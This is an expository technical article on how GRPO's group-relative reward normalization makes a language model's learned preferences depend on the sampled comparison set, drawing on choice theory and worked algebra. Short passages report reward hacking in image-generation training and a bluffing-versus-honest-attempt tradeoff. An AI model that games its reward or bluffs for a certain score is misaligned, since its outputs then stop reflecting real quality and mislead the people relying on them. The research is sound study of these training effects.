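# How the sampled comparison set affects preferences learned from group-relative rewards

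## How rewards are scored against a group, and how choice depends on a set

Group-relative training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. For each prompt, the training program draws several responses from the model, a scorer gives each one a number, and the program makes the higher-scoring responses more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train a mathematics model and used again in 2025 for its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

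Under such a method, a response is rewarded only by comparison with others, so its reward depends on which other responses happened to be sampled. This dependence might average out over many rounds of training, or it might have a lasting effect on what the trained model prefers. Economists and psychologists have studied a closely related question about people since the 1950s, whether someone's choice between two things changes with what else is on offer. They have exact definitions for several ways the choice can change.

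### From a reward to a change in the model

In training, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The model builds a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a response, the response receives a numerical *reward*, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more probable. The reward may come from a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer against an answer key, or from a *judge*, a model or person that scores or ranks responses.

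A raw reward is a noisy signal. Suppose every response to an easy prompt earns between 8 and 9 points out of 10. If training made each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward, it would reinforce every response it sampled, even the worst. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, an estimate of how well the model usually does on that prompt. The result, sometimes rescaled, is the *advantage*. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

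Before GRPO, the usual method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a second neural network. This *value model* is trained alongside the policy to predict, from any point in a response, how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because a reward model usually scores only the last one. GRPO instead draws several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps three sets of model weights in memory, for the current policy, the reference policy and the value model, while GRPO keeps only the first two.

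*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds a reason that applies to long chains of reasoning. A model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote early in a response, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. The same paper compares PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one of its settings at the common default value, but came close once the researchers tuned that setting. The main reasons to use the group mean are therefore that it takes less computation and is more convenient. DeepSeek's reason for adopting groups was not that a response's quality depends on the responses it is compared with, although *DeepSeekMath* does note that relative scoring suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

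Write G for the number of responses in the group, r₁ to r_G for their rewards, m for the mean of those rewards and s for their standard deviation. The GRPO advantage of response i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},\qquad m=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-m)^2}$$

Subtracting the mean is called *centring*, and dividing by the standard deviation is called *scaling*. If all the rewards are equal, the formula gives zero over zero, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) defines the advantage as zero in that case. A response's *groupmates* are the other responses in its group.

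A group of four responses with rewards 9, 7, 7 and 1 has a mean of 6 and a population standard deviation of 3. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67, which sum to zero, as in every group. Training makes the first three responses more likely and the fourth less likely, with the strongest adjustment to the fourth. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response receives that response's advantage, whether it belongs to a good sentence or a bad one.

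GRPO discourages large changes to the policy in two ways. It ignores any gain from moving a probability more than a set fraction away from its old value within one round of updates. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is a weight, called beta, multiplied by an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

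Settings vary between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and a beta of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses and a beta of 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and adds a small constant to the standard deviation to keep the division stable. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits the penalty. Both papers keep the centring and the scaling. So far, the group-relative advantage has remained standard while the penalty has become optional. When the penalty is weak or absent, there is less to limit how far the advantages move the policy.

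### Choosing from a set

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the standard definition of a choice that ignores its surroundings in 1959. Write P(i | C) for the probability that someone chooses option i from the set C. *Luce's choice axiom* requires that, for any two options i and j in C and any larger set C′ that contains C,

$$\frac{P(i\mid C)}{P(j\mid C)}=\frac{P(i\mid C')}{P(j\mid C')}$$

Under the axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. This is the probabilistic version of a more general requirement, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), that a third option should not change the preference between two others. A diner violates IIA by picking apple pie over blueberry, then switching to blueberry after hearing that there is also cherry.

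One familiar rule satisfies Luce's axiom automatically. The softmax gives each option a fixed utility u and chooses with probability

$$P(i\mid C)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{k\in C}e^{u_k}}$$

Dividing the expression for i by the expression for j cancels the sums and leaves e raised to the power (u_i − u_j), which doesn't depend on any other option. For example, if options A and B have weights (the values of e raised to u) of 3 and 1, a chooser offered only those two takes A 75% of the time and B 25%. Adding an option with weight 4 changes the shares to 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. A and B each lose half their share, so the odds between them are still three to one.

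This argument relies on the utilities being fixed, not on the shape of the formula. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general model in which an option's utility may depend on the whole set on offer. If that utility equals the logarithm of the observed choice probability, the softmax reproduces any pattern of choice, including patterns that break Luce's axiom. So knowing that a system ends in a softmax, as language models do when they pick a token, is not enough to tell whether its preferences depend on the set.

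Two weaker requirements are worth having, because a chooser can fail Luce's axiom without doing anything strange. *Regularity* says that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there:

$$P(i\mid C')\le P(i\mid C)$$

A *stable order* requires only that if i is more popular than j in the small set, it stays more popular in the larger one. Luce's axiom implies both regularity and a stable order. If a new option takes some share of the choices and the old options divide the rest in their old proportions, every old option shrinks by the same factor, so none can grow or overtake another. Neither of the two weaker requirements implies the other. If shares of 60 and 40 become 65 and 33 when a new option takes 2, the order is stable, but the first option's growth violates regularity. The order can also reverse without violating regularity when two options are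 similar.

### Similar options, decoys and compromises

Suppose 52% of the diners in a small town choose the pizzeria and 48% choose the Thai restaurant. A second pizzeria opens and takes 26%. Under Luce's axiom, the first pizzeria should keep about 38% and the Thai restaurant about 36%. More likely, the new pizzeria will take most of its customers from the first, leaving, say, 28% for the first pizzeria and 46% for the Thai restaurant. That would reverse the order of the two original restaurants even though no diner's preferences had changed. This is an example of the *similarity effect*, which researchers associate with the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1972 work, in which a new option takes a disproportionate share from the options most like it.

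The economist Gérard Debreu raised the extreme case in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and it is now usually told as the story of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus, identical except for its paint. Luce's axiom requires the odds between car and red bus to stay equal, and the buses are interchangeable, so each option must get a third. But a commuter who does not care about paint will still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of car against red bus have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the commuter has been consistent throughout. This matters for group-relative training because all the responses in a group come from one policy, and near-copies of the same answer are common.

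The similarity effect is consistent with regularity, which Luce described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no data had refuted. The *attraction effect*, or decoy effect, violates it. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two numbers. One beer cost 1.80 dollars for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Its competitor cost 2.60 dollars and had a rating of 70. The decoy cost 1.80 dollars and had a rating of 40, so it was worse than the first beer but not clearly worse than the second, which cost more. Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but adding them increased the share of the options that dominated them. In one of the car problems, the share of the car that dominated the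 decoy rose from 44% without the decoy to 66% with it, which violates regularity and also reverses which of the two original cars was more popular.

That was one of the larger shifts. Across all the products, the target's share rose by an average of about 9 percentage points between groups of students, with increases in 18 of 24 comparisons. When 93 of the students came back two weeks later and chose again without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

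Two of the mechanisms they considered closely resemble methods used in machine training. Someone who compares every pair and picks the option with the most wins will lean towards the target, because the target easily beats the decoy and the competitor may not. A decoy priced between the target and the competitor reduces the spread of prices, which makes the target's price advantage larger when measured in standard deviations. GRPO also divides by a spread that partly depends on the other alternatives, although it scales one overall reward and has no separate attributes to reweight.

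In the *compromise effect*, an option is chosen more often when it is in the middle of the set, even if no option is inferior. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, asked 372 students to choose among products that were each better in one respect and worse in another. In the cleanest case, one calculator battery lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion, and another lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. Some students also saw an unavailable battery with 10 hours and no corrosion, which put the 12-hour battery in the middle, and 66% chose it. Others saw an unavailable battery with 16 hours and a 6% chance, which put the 14-hour battery in the middle. Only 40% of them chose the 12-hour battery, so the majority preference reversed. Over eleven such comparisons, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the gains were statistically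 significant.

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best justify, and "it beats that one outright" is an easy justification. Students who expected their classmates to evaluate their choices showed an attraction effect about 17 points stronger. The compromise effect changed by only 2.6 points, so his explanation fits the attraction effect better than the compromise effect.

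### How well the human effects have held up

Many studies have replicated the attraction effect. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (2016) lists findings in gambles, consumer products, visual judgments and movement planning, as well as in animals and slime mould. *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice* (2012) found the effect when the same people faced the choice with different decoys. That experiment also tested the similarity effect with decoys in two positions, and the result was statistically significant in only one.

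The main challenge came from *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), which found no attraction effect in any of 19 studies with more natural options, where people tasted a drink or looked at a photograph of a hotel room. One decoy seemed to have the opposite effect. When a watered-down grape drink was added, the share of people choosing normal grape over cherry fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of significance.

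Their gambling experiments isolate the cause better because they hold the options constant. When the chances of winning were printed as numbers, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28% in one study and from 21% to 37% in another. When the same chances were drawn as the shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 24% to 26% and from 34% to 35%. Frederick and colleagues concluded that the effect occurs mostly in highly stylized choices in which every attribute is a number.

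Later results suggest that this goes somewhat too far, but they do not support the large effects reported in the early studies. *Attraction to similar options* (2020) found that people chose the dominating option 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Only 7 of the 38 participants differed reliably from chance, and two of those chose the dominating option less often than chance. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (2025) analysed records of wine purchases in the United Kingdom and found a bias towards wines that were both better and cheaper than others in the choice set. The bias was much weaker among people who bought wine often. Purchase records are weaker evidence than an experiment because the wines were not randomly assigned to the shelves.

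*Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. In its experiments, the attraction effect appeared in proportion to how well the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people cared about. If that is right, a decoy sometimes works because it carries information, and people who respond to it are not simply making a mistake.

The attraction effect is real, but its size depends heavily on how the options look and who is choosing. Simonson's compromise results came from students choosing between pairs of numbers, the same kind of material that produced the large attraction effects, so it would be rash to assume that his 17.5-point figure holds in a different setting. None of these figures predicts how a language model will behave. The definitions still apply, since anyone with choice frequencies from two sets can check the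 odds, the regularity and the order.

### Groupmates and menus

The students comparing beers and batteries could see all their options. In ordinary GRPO, the model samples each response separately, without access to the others in its group. These groupmates affect only the advantage, which the program computes afterwards, and the model's responses are no longer compared with a group once training ends.

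When a user asks the finished model for a cover letter, there is no comparison set. The policy assigns a probability to letter A and to letter B, and the odds between them are a single number. Dependence on groupmates would mean that these odds differed because of what else the policy had sampled during training.

When a user instead describes three flats and asks which to rent, the finished model is choosing from a menu. Adding a fourth flat changes the prompt, which can shift the odds between the first two for reasons unrelated to GRPO. For example, the model may have picked up human habits of choice from the human writing it was trained on. Tests that add an option to the prompt therefore measure the model's sensitivity to menus. A decoy effect in such a test is weak evidence that groupmates shaped the model's preferences, unless a comparable model trained without groups doesn't show the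 effect. Completely consistent choices among flats don't rule out that influence either, because the model's preferences among cover letters could still depend on which responses happened to be sampled during training.

### Where dependence on the set can enter

During training, the comparison set can first affect the reward through the judge. A rule that checks a final answer against a key gives a response the same reward whatever else is in the group. A judge that reads all the responses side by side, ranks them, or counts how many others each one beats may score the same response differently in a different group. The reward then depends on the set before GRPO does any calculation.

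Normalization can make a response's advantage depend on the rest of the group even when the judge scores each response consistently. In the group with rewards 9, 7, 7 and 1, a response with a reward of 7 had an advantage of +0.33. If the response with a reward of 1 is replaced by another with a reward of 9, the mean rises to 8 and the standard deviation falls to 1. The response's reward is still 7, but its advantage is now −1, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely.

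Training uses many groups, however, and the outcome that matters is the *fixed point*, the policy that further training leaves unchanged on average. Chance differences between groups may cancel out during training, but the policy itself generates the groupmates, so the typical comparison set changes as the policy does. Vojnovic and Yun show that the policy GRPO settles on differs in form from the one that a fixed reward with a standard KL penalty would produce.

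The last route is carry-over between prompts. Each training step for *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and all 512 responses contributed to updating the same parameters. Suppose that terse answers to cooking questions happen to be grouped with rambling ones and so earn large advantages. The update that makes the model terser about cooking may also make it terser about tenancy law, even though terse answers there were not compared with such weak ones.

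## Working out what normalization does to fixed scores

In the simplest case, each response is scored independently of the others in its group, for example by an answer key or a reward model that takes one response at a time. The comparison set can then affect the normalized score only through centring and scaling, and we can calculate the exact size of that effect with simple algebra.

Changing the other responses in a group can reverse the sign of a response's advantage without changing its size. Suppose a response scores 0.6 in a group of four. If the other three each score 0.2, the group has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.173, so the response's advantage is +1.73. If the other three each score 0.9, the mean is 0.825, the standard deviation is 0.130, and the advantage is −1.73.

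### Adding a third response

The other responses in a group also affect how far apart two responses' scores are after normalization. The table shows how adding a third response changes the gap between responses scored 0.8 and 0.6.

| Third response | Advantage of 0.8 | Advantage of 0.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.0 | +0.98 | +0.39 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 2.45 |
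| 1.0 | 0.00 | −1.22 | 1.22 |

In a group of two, the 0.8 response gets an advantage of +1 and the 0.6 response gets −1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.79 would produce the same values because, as Vojnovic and Yun point out, the advantage in a group of two depends only on which response scored higher. Adding a third response that scores 0.0 lifts the 0.6 response above the group mean, so training reinforces it instead of discouraging it. The very low score also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap between the original two responses' advantages to less than a third of its former size. The 0.8 response stays ahead of the 0.6 response in every row.

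*CoRPO* (2025) treats this change of sign as a practical problem. When a judge gives partial credit, a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average. That often happens early in training and on hard tasks, where most answers are wrong. The paper argues that training should never reinforce a failed response. This may be too strict, since a partly correct attempt can be a step towards a correct one. If the policy later produces better answers, the group mean will rise and the same wrong answer will start to get negative advantages. Otherwise, training will have made a wrong answer more common.

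### A formula for one response

A single formula covers all these examples. Write r for the response's score, μ for the mean of its groupmates' scores and v for the variance of those scores (the average squared distance from μ). Let d = r − μ, the amount by which the response beats its average groupmate. The group consists of one response at r and G − 1 responses that average μ, so its mean is μ + d/G, and centring leaves

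$$r-m=\frac{G-1}{G}\,d$$

The group's variance has one part from the spread among the groupmates and another from the distance between them and the response:

$$s^2=\frac{G-1}{G}\,v+\frac{G-1}{G^2}\,d^2=\frac{G-1}{G^2}\left(Gv+d^2\right)$$

Dividing the centred score by s gives

$$A=\frac{\sqrt{G-1}\;d}{\sqrt{Gv+d^2}}$$

When the response scoring 0.6 is grouped with responses scoring 0.8 and 0.0, μ is 0.4, v is 0.16 and d is 0.2. With G = 3, the formula gives 0.39, as in the table.

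The advantage has the same sign as d, so training reinforces a response exactly when its score is above the average of its groupmates' scores. The advantage's size cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is 1.73 in a group of four and 3.87 in a group of sixteen. A response reaches that limit whenever its groupmates all have the same score and its own score differs, however slightly. A score of 0.6 beside three scores of 0.599 gets the same +1.73 as it did beside three scores of 0.2.

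Some descriptions of GRPO, including the one in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. In a group of four, this shrinks every advantage by about 13%, so 1.73 becomes 1.5. The factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it doesn't change the signs or order of the advantages.

### Why the order survives

Within one group, normalization cannot reverse the order of two scores, because it subtracts the same mean from every score and divides by the same standard deviation. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point for any group whose scores are not all equal. However, two responses to a prompt will usually appear in different groups, so the lower-scoring one might still receive a higher normalized score on average if the other responses in its groups are weaker.

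The formula rules this out. Suppose response x has a higher fixed score than response y. Draw any G − 1 groupmates from the policy, and imagine placing first x and then y among them. The groupmates are identical in both cases, so μ and v are too, and only d differs. If v is above zero, the slope of the advantage with respect to d is

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial d}=\frac{\sqrt{G-1}\;Gv}{(Gv+d^2)^{3/2}}>0$$

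so x earns more than y. If v is zero, the advantage is −√(G − 1) for negative d, zero when d is zero and +√(G − 1) for positive d, so it still never falls as d rises. With every possible set of groupmates, x therefore earns at least as much as y.

GRPO samples the responses in a group independently, so x and y have the same distribution of groupmates. Averaging over that distribution preserves the inequality, so the expected advantage of x, the higher-scoring response, is at least as high as that of y. The inequality is strict if the policy has any chance of producing x, because the groupmates could then all be copies of x, in which case x's advantage is zero and y's is −√(G − 1).

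This result is about averages. In a single training step, a response scoring 0.8 may be grouped with three scoring 0.9 and get a normalized score of −1.73, while one scoring 0.6 is grouped with three scoring 0.2 and gets +1.73. A long response may never be sampled twice, so the average has to be taken over many similar responses. The proof also assumes fixed scores, so it doesn't cover noisy scores or win rates.

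With fixed scores, then, the comparison set determines how strongly and in which direction training pushes on a response, but it doesn't change which of two responses to the same prompt training favours on average. Across different prompts, the order can reverse. An answer scoring 0.6 on a prompt where the model usually does badly can have a higher expected advantage than an answer scoring 0.8 on a prompt where it usually does well.

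### How scaling weights pass/fail prompts

The comparison across prompts is easiest to follow when every response scores either 1 or 0, as in most training on mathematics and code. If a share q of the group passes, the mean is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The two possible advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

When 8 of 16 responses pass, each pass gets a scaled advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. When only one passes, it gets +3.87 and the fifteen failures get −0.26 each. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would produce the same advantages because, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes, the scaled advantages in a group with two reward values depend only on how many responses receive each value.

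*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this lopsidedness in a mixed set of training tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt before any training. The model got 48% of physics responses right, and their advantages were nearly symmetric. It got only 16% right on instruction-following prompts, where most responses had a small negative advantage and a few had very large positive ones.

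The advantages show how hard training pushes on each response. To find the influence of the whole prompt, let S₊ be the average change to the model's parameters that would make a passing response more likely, and S₋ the same for a failing response. The group's update is the average of these changes, weighted by the advantages:

$$q\,A_{\text{pass}}\,S_+ + (1-q)\,A_{\text{fail}}\,S_- = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\left(S_+-S_-\right)$$

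The bracket gives the direction, towards passing responses and away from failing ones, and the square root is the prompt's weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the identity is exact for any group size at the first update after sampling, without the KL penalty. As the group grows, q approaches the prompt's true pass rate p, and the weight approaches √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.22 at 5% or 95%, and zero if the model always passes or always fails.

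Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that GRPO gives hard and easy prompts too little weight. Zichen Liu and colleagues, whose work Bay and Yearick discuss, had objected that scaling gives them too much. Both are right, because the first group compares GRPO with equal weighting and the second compares it with centring alone. With equal weighting, a prompt with a 5% pass rate would count as much as one with a 50% pass rate. Under GRPO it counts 44% as much, and with centring alone, where the weight is p(1 − p), it would count 19% as much.

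Scaling also changes what training maximizes. With centring alone, training maximizes the average pass rate, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on any prompt. Scaling multiplies the value of that gain by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate. This factor is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. Assuming very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 13.9% of the total weight with centring alone and 24.7% with scaling. Because habits carry over between prompts, the weighting can determine whether the model learns a habit that helps on hard problems but hurts on those of medium difficulty.

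Evidence about the effect on training is more limited. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a pass rate of 99% with scaling and 88% without. But scaled updates are at least twice as large at every pass rate, so larger steps may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues trained a real model with 1.5 billion parameters without the weight. The share of questions it always answered correctly rose faster than under ordinary GRPO, and fewer questions remained that it never answered correctly.

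### What small groups get wrong

A group of eight responses gives only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If all the responses pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so only mixed groups change the model. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimate is biased in a predictable direction when only mixed groups are counted.

Suppose the true pass rate is 5%. About two thirds of groups of eight contain no passing response and drop out. In the mixed groups that remain, the average share of passing responses is about 15%, three times the true rate. With centring alone, a passing response should receive 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, but it receives 0.83 on average. On an easy prompt, the rare failing response likewise receives too small a penalty.

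Yang and colleagues calculate how often this happens in groups of two to eight, assuming pass rates are spread evenly. For prompts with a pass rate below 50%, the advantage in a mixed group is too low more than 63% of the time. Below 25%, it is too low more than 78% of the time. Below 12.5%, it is always too low, because a mixed group of up to eight contains at least one pass, so its observed pass rate is at least one in eight. The same percentages apply to prompts with pass rates above 50%, 75% and 87.5%, except that the advantage is too high.

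The bias arises only when we condition on the group being mixed. Over all groups, as Yang and colleagues state, the average error is zero. The average update is more accurate than the paper's title suggests, at least with centring alone. The 0.83 that a correct response receives is almost exactly seven eighths of 0.95, and the missing eighth comes from including the response in its own group's mean. *Le Critique* (2026) and Bay and Yearick both show that this only multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, a constant that adjusting the learning rate can offset. Wrong answers on the same prompt receive about −0.145 in mixed groups, where −0.05 would be correct, but zero in groups where every response fails. Averaged over both kinds of group, their penalty is again seven eighths of the correct value.

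Scaling introduces an error that does not cancel. A lone correct answer in a group of eight gets a scaled score of √7, or 2.65, however rare correct answers are. If the true pass rate is 1%, using the true mean and standard deviation would give 9.95. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate receives on average only 54% of the update that a very large group would give it, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate receives 93%. Reaching 95% would take a group of 69 responses for the first prompt and 11 for the second. In their simulation with groups of eight, scaling raised the share of the update going to extreme prompts from 14.3% to only 17.0%, compared with the 24.7% predicted for very large groups. Group size therefore affects which prompts influence the model most, even when scores are perfectly consistent.

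Yang and colleagues also checked their result on a real model, Qwen3-4B-Base. From each of two mathematics datasets, they took 50 prompts on which exactly one of eight responses was correct, and sampled 128 new responses to each prompt. Fewer than 16 of the 128 were correct on 24 prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, which is less than half of the prompts in both cases. On those prompts, the true pass rate was probably below the one in eight observed in the small group. The check confirms that large errors are common, but not that they are mostly in one direction.

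Their correction gives more weight to correct answers on prompts that look hard compared with the model's recent record, and less to those on easy prompts. It raised the model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7, while doubling the group size to 16 without the correction gave 47.0. When both methods could generate the same total number of tokens, the corrected version scored 48.0. These gains are useful, but they may not come from correcting the bias, since extra weight on hard problems might help for other reasons.

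### When nearly equal scores look far apart

Pass/fail scoring limits how much dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a difference, because in a group of eight with both passes and fails, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.5. With graded scores, it can be arbitrarily small. A group with scores of 0.702, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.698 gets advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as a group with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. If the scorer is accurate only to within 0.01, the ranking in the first group may be entirely due to error, but training gives it the same weight as the ranking in the second.

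Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for *reward hacking* in image generation, where scores keep rising while the images get worse. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. With a scorer called HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160 while their scores kept rising. With another scorer, UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Scaling could plausibly cause this even if the scorer were only slightly biased. Once the images in a group are equally good in other respects, a small but consistent preference for darker ones decides the ranking, and the division gives it full weight. The order-preservation proof doesn't rule this out, because normalization preserves the order of the scores, including any mistakes in them.

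Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that a pairwise judge ranks below it. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models on their own benchmark of 600 prompts, which measures how closely an image follows its prompt.

| Reward used in training | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores combined | 61.81 |
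| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 |
| Win rate computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rate from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

Pref-GRPO beat the best score-based method by 5.84 points, and its images did not drift. The row above it in the table tests the diagnosis better, because it keeps the UnifiedReward scores and only converts them to win rates. This conversion added 0.70 points, so most of the gain came from using a different judge. But it also greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which is better evidence that the form of the reward matters.

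Wang and colleagues' explanation, that win rates avoid the magnification because they are more spread out, is harder to accept. Pref-GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, so the average squared advantage in a group is always 1. If the scores are evenly spaced, converting them to win rates doesn't change any of the advantages. The conversion does limit outliers, which may be why it helped. In a group of eight without ties, the top image's advantage is at most 1.53, compared with 2.65 when training uses scores.

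*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) isolates the effect of dividing by the standard deviation more cleanly, using text. When a reward model gave noisy, tightly clustered scores, training without the division produced responses that were better and more varied. When the rewards were sparse and noise-free, the division made little difference. These results are consistent with the division doing harm by magnifying scoring errors.

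Normalization can greatly magnify a small reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of up to 40 people who had named the item. If one list in a group contains an item that a single person named and the other lists score nothing, that list earns the same advantage as if all 40 people had named the item. The paper describes this fortyfold magnification as a worst case. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps, when its KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. A different model, trained with an added control on length, remained stable under the same scaling.

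## Finding when a third response can reverse the order of two others

The proof that normalization preserves order assumed that every response has one fixed score. Many scorers don't work that way. A judging model may give the same essay 7 on one run and 8 on the next, and two people may disagree about which of two essays is better. When scores vary, training can favour one response over another on average, then reverse that preference because a third response has become more common.

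### Frequent winners and high averages

In a group of two, the advantage depends on which response scores higher, not by how much. Vojnovic and Yun show that when rewards are random, a response's expected advantage is the probability that it outscores its groupmate minus the probability that it scores lower. A response that usually wins by a little therefore has a higher expected advantage than one that occasionally wins by a lot.

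Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt. X always scores 0.5. Y scores 1.0 with probability 0.4 and 0.4 with probability 0.6, for a mean of 0.64. Z always scores 0.7. Y has a higher mean than X, but X outscores Y 60% of the time.

Let x, y and z be the shares of the three responses among the groupmates, adding up to 1. X gains 0.2 on average against Y and always loses to Z. Y loses 0.2 on average against X, and also against Z, which it beats 40% of the time. Two copies of the same response have an expected advantage of zero against each other. The expected advantages are therefore

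$$A_X=0.2y-z,\qquad A_Y=-0.2x-0.2z,\qquad A_X-A_Y=0.2-z$$

Training favours X over Y when Z makes up less than 20% of the other responses in the group, and Y over X when Z makes up more. The score distributions of X and Y each stay the same as Z's share changes.

Scaling by the group's standard deviation causes this reversal. With centring alone, the expected advantage depends on a response's mean score, so Y stays ahead of X whatever else is in the group. Scaling also preserves this order in a very large group, because the standard deviation hardly changes from one draw to the next. Vojnovic and Yun show that the expected advantage then approaches the difference between the response's mean score and the policy's mean score, divided by the policy's standard deviation. This standard deviation is the same for every response, so responses keep the order of their mean scores.

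How large a group must be for Y to lead depends on how often the policy produces each response. If all the other responses in the group are X, a single Y gets +√(G − 1) when it scores 1.0 and −√(G − 1) when it scores 0.4. Its expected advantage is −0.2√(G − 1), while another X in its place would get zero, so X leads at any group size. Even if the policy produces Y a tenth of the time and X otherwise, X still leads in a group of eight. Scaling can therefore discourage a risky response that is better on average, especially while that response is rare.

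Larger groups don't always reduce the distortion steadily. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where training settles for one reward that depends on the group, and found that the effect of scaling rises and falls as groups get larger.

*Honesty Is a Race* describes a similar choice between attempting a task, which earns the larger reward only if the attempt is valid, and bluffing for a smaller but certain one. With centring alone, training favours the option with the higher expected reward. Scaling shifts the point at which training switches from one option to the other. If a valid attempt earns only slightly more than a bluff, the rewards in a group where every attempt is valid have a tiny spread, and dividing by it strongly reinforces the attempts, so in this case the distortion happens to favour honesty.

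Experiments on forecasting show the same kind of error in trained models. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event, rewarding them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an average reward of −0.61, and a forecast of 99% has an average reward of −1.39. But the 99% forecast gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training with groups of two favors it.

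With simulated events, GRPO pushed forecasts to about 1% for events less likely than not and 99% for the rest. The average gap between forecasts and actual frequencies was 0.24, and it fell to 0.002 when Bereket and Leskovec removed the scaling. They then trained Qwen3-4B, using groups of four responses, to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.29 with scaling and 0.04 without, although the models were about equally accurate at yes-or-no prediction.

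The error also depended on the other forecasts in the group. Scaling barely changed the expected advantages when the forecasts were spread evenly over the whole range, but it overstated the advantage of overconfident forecasts when the group clustered around the true probability. All the forecasts in a group are scored on the same outcome. If most of them are above 50%, their rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

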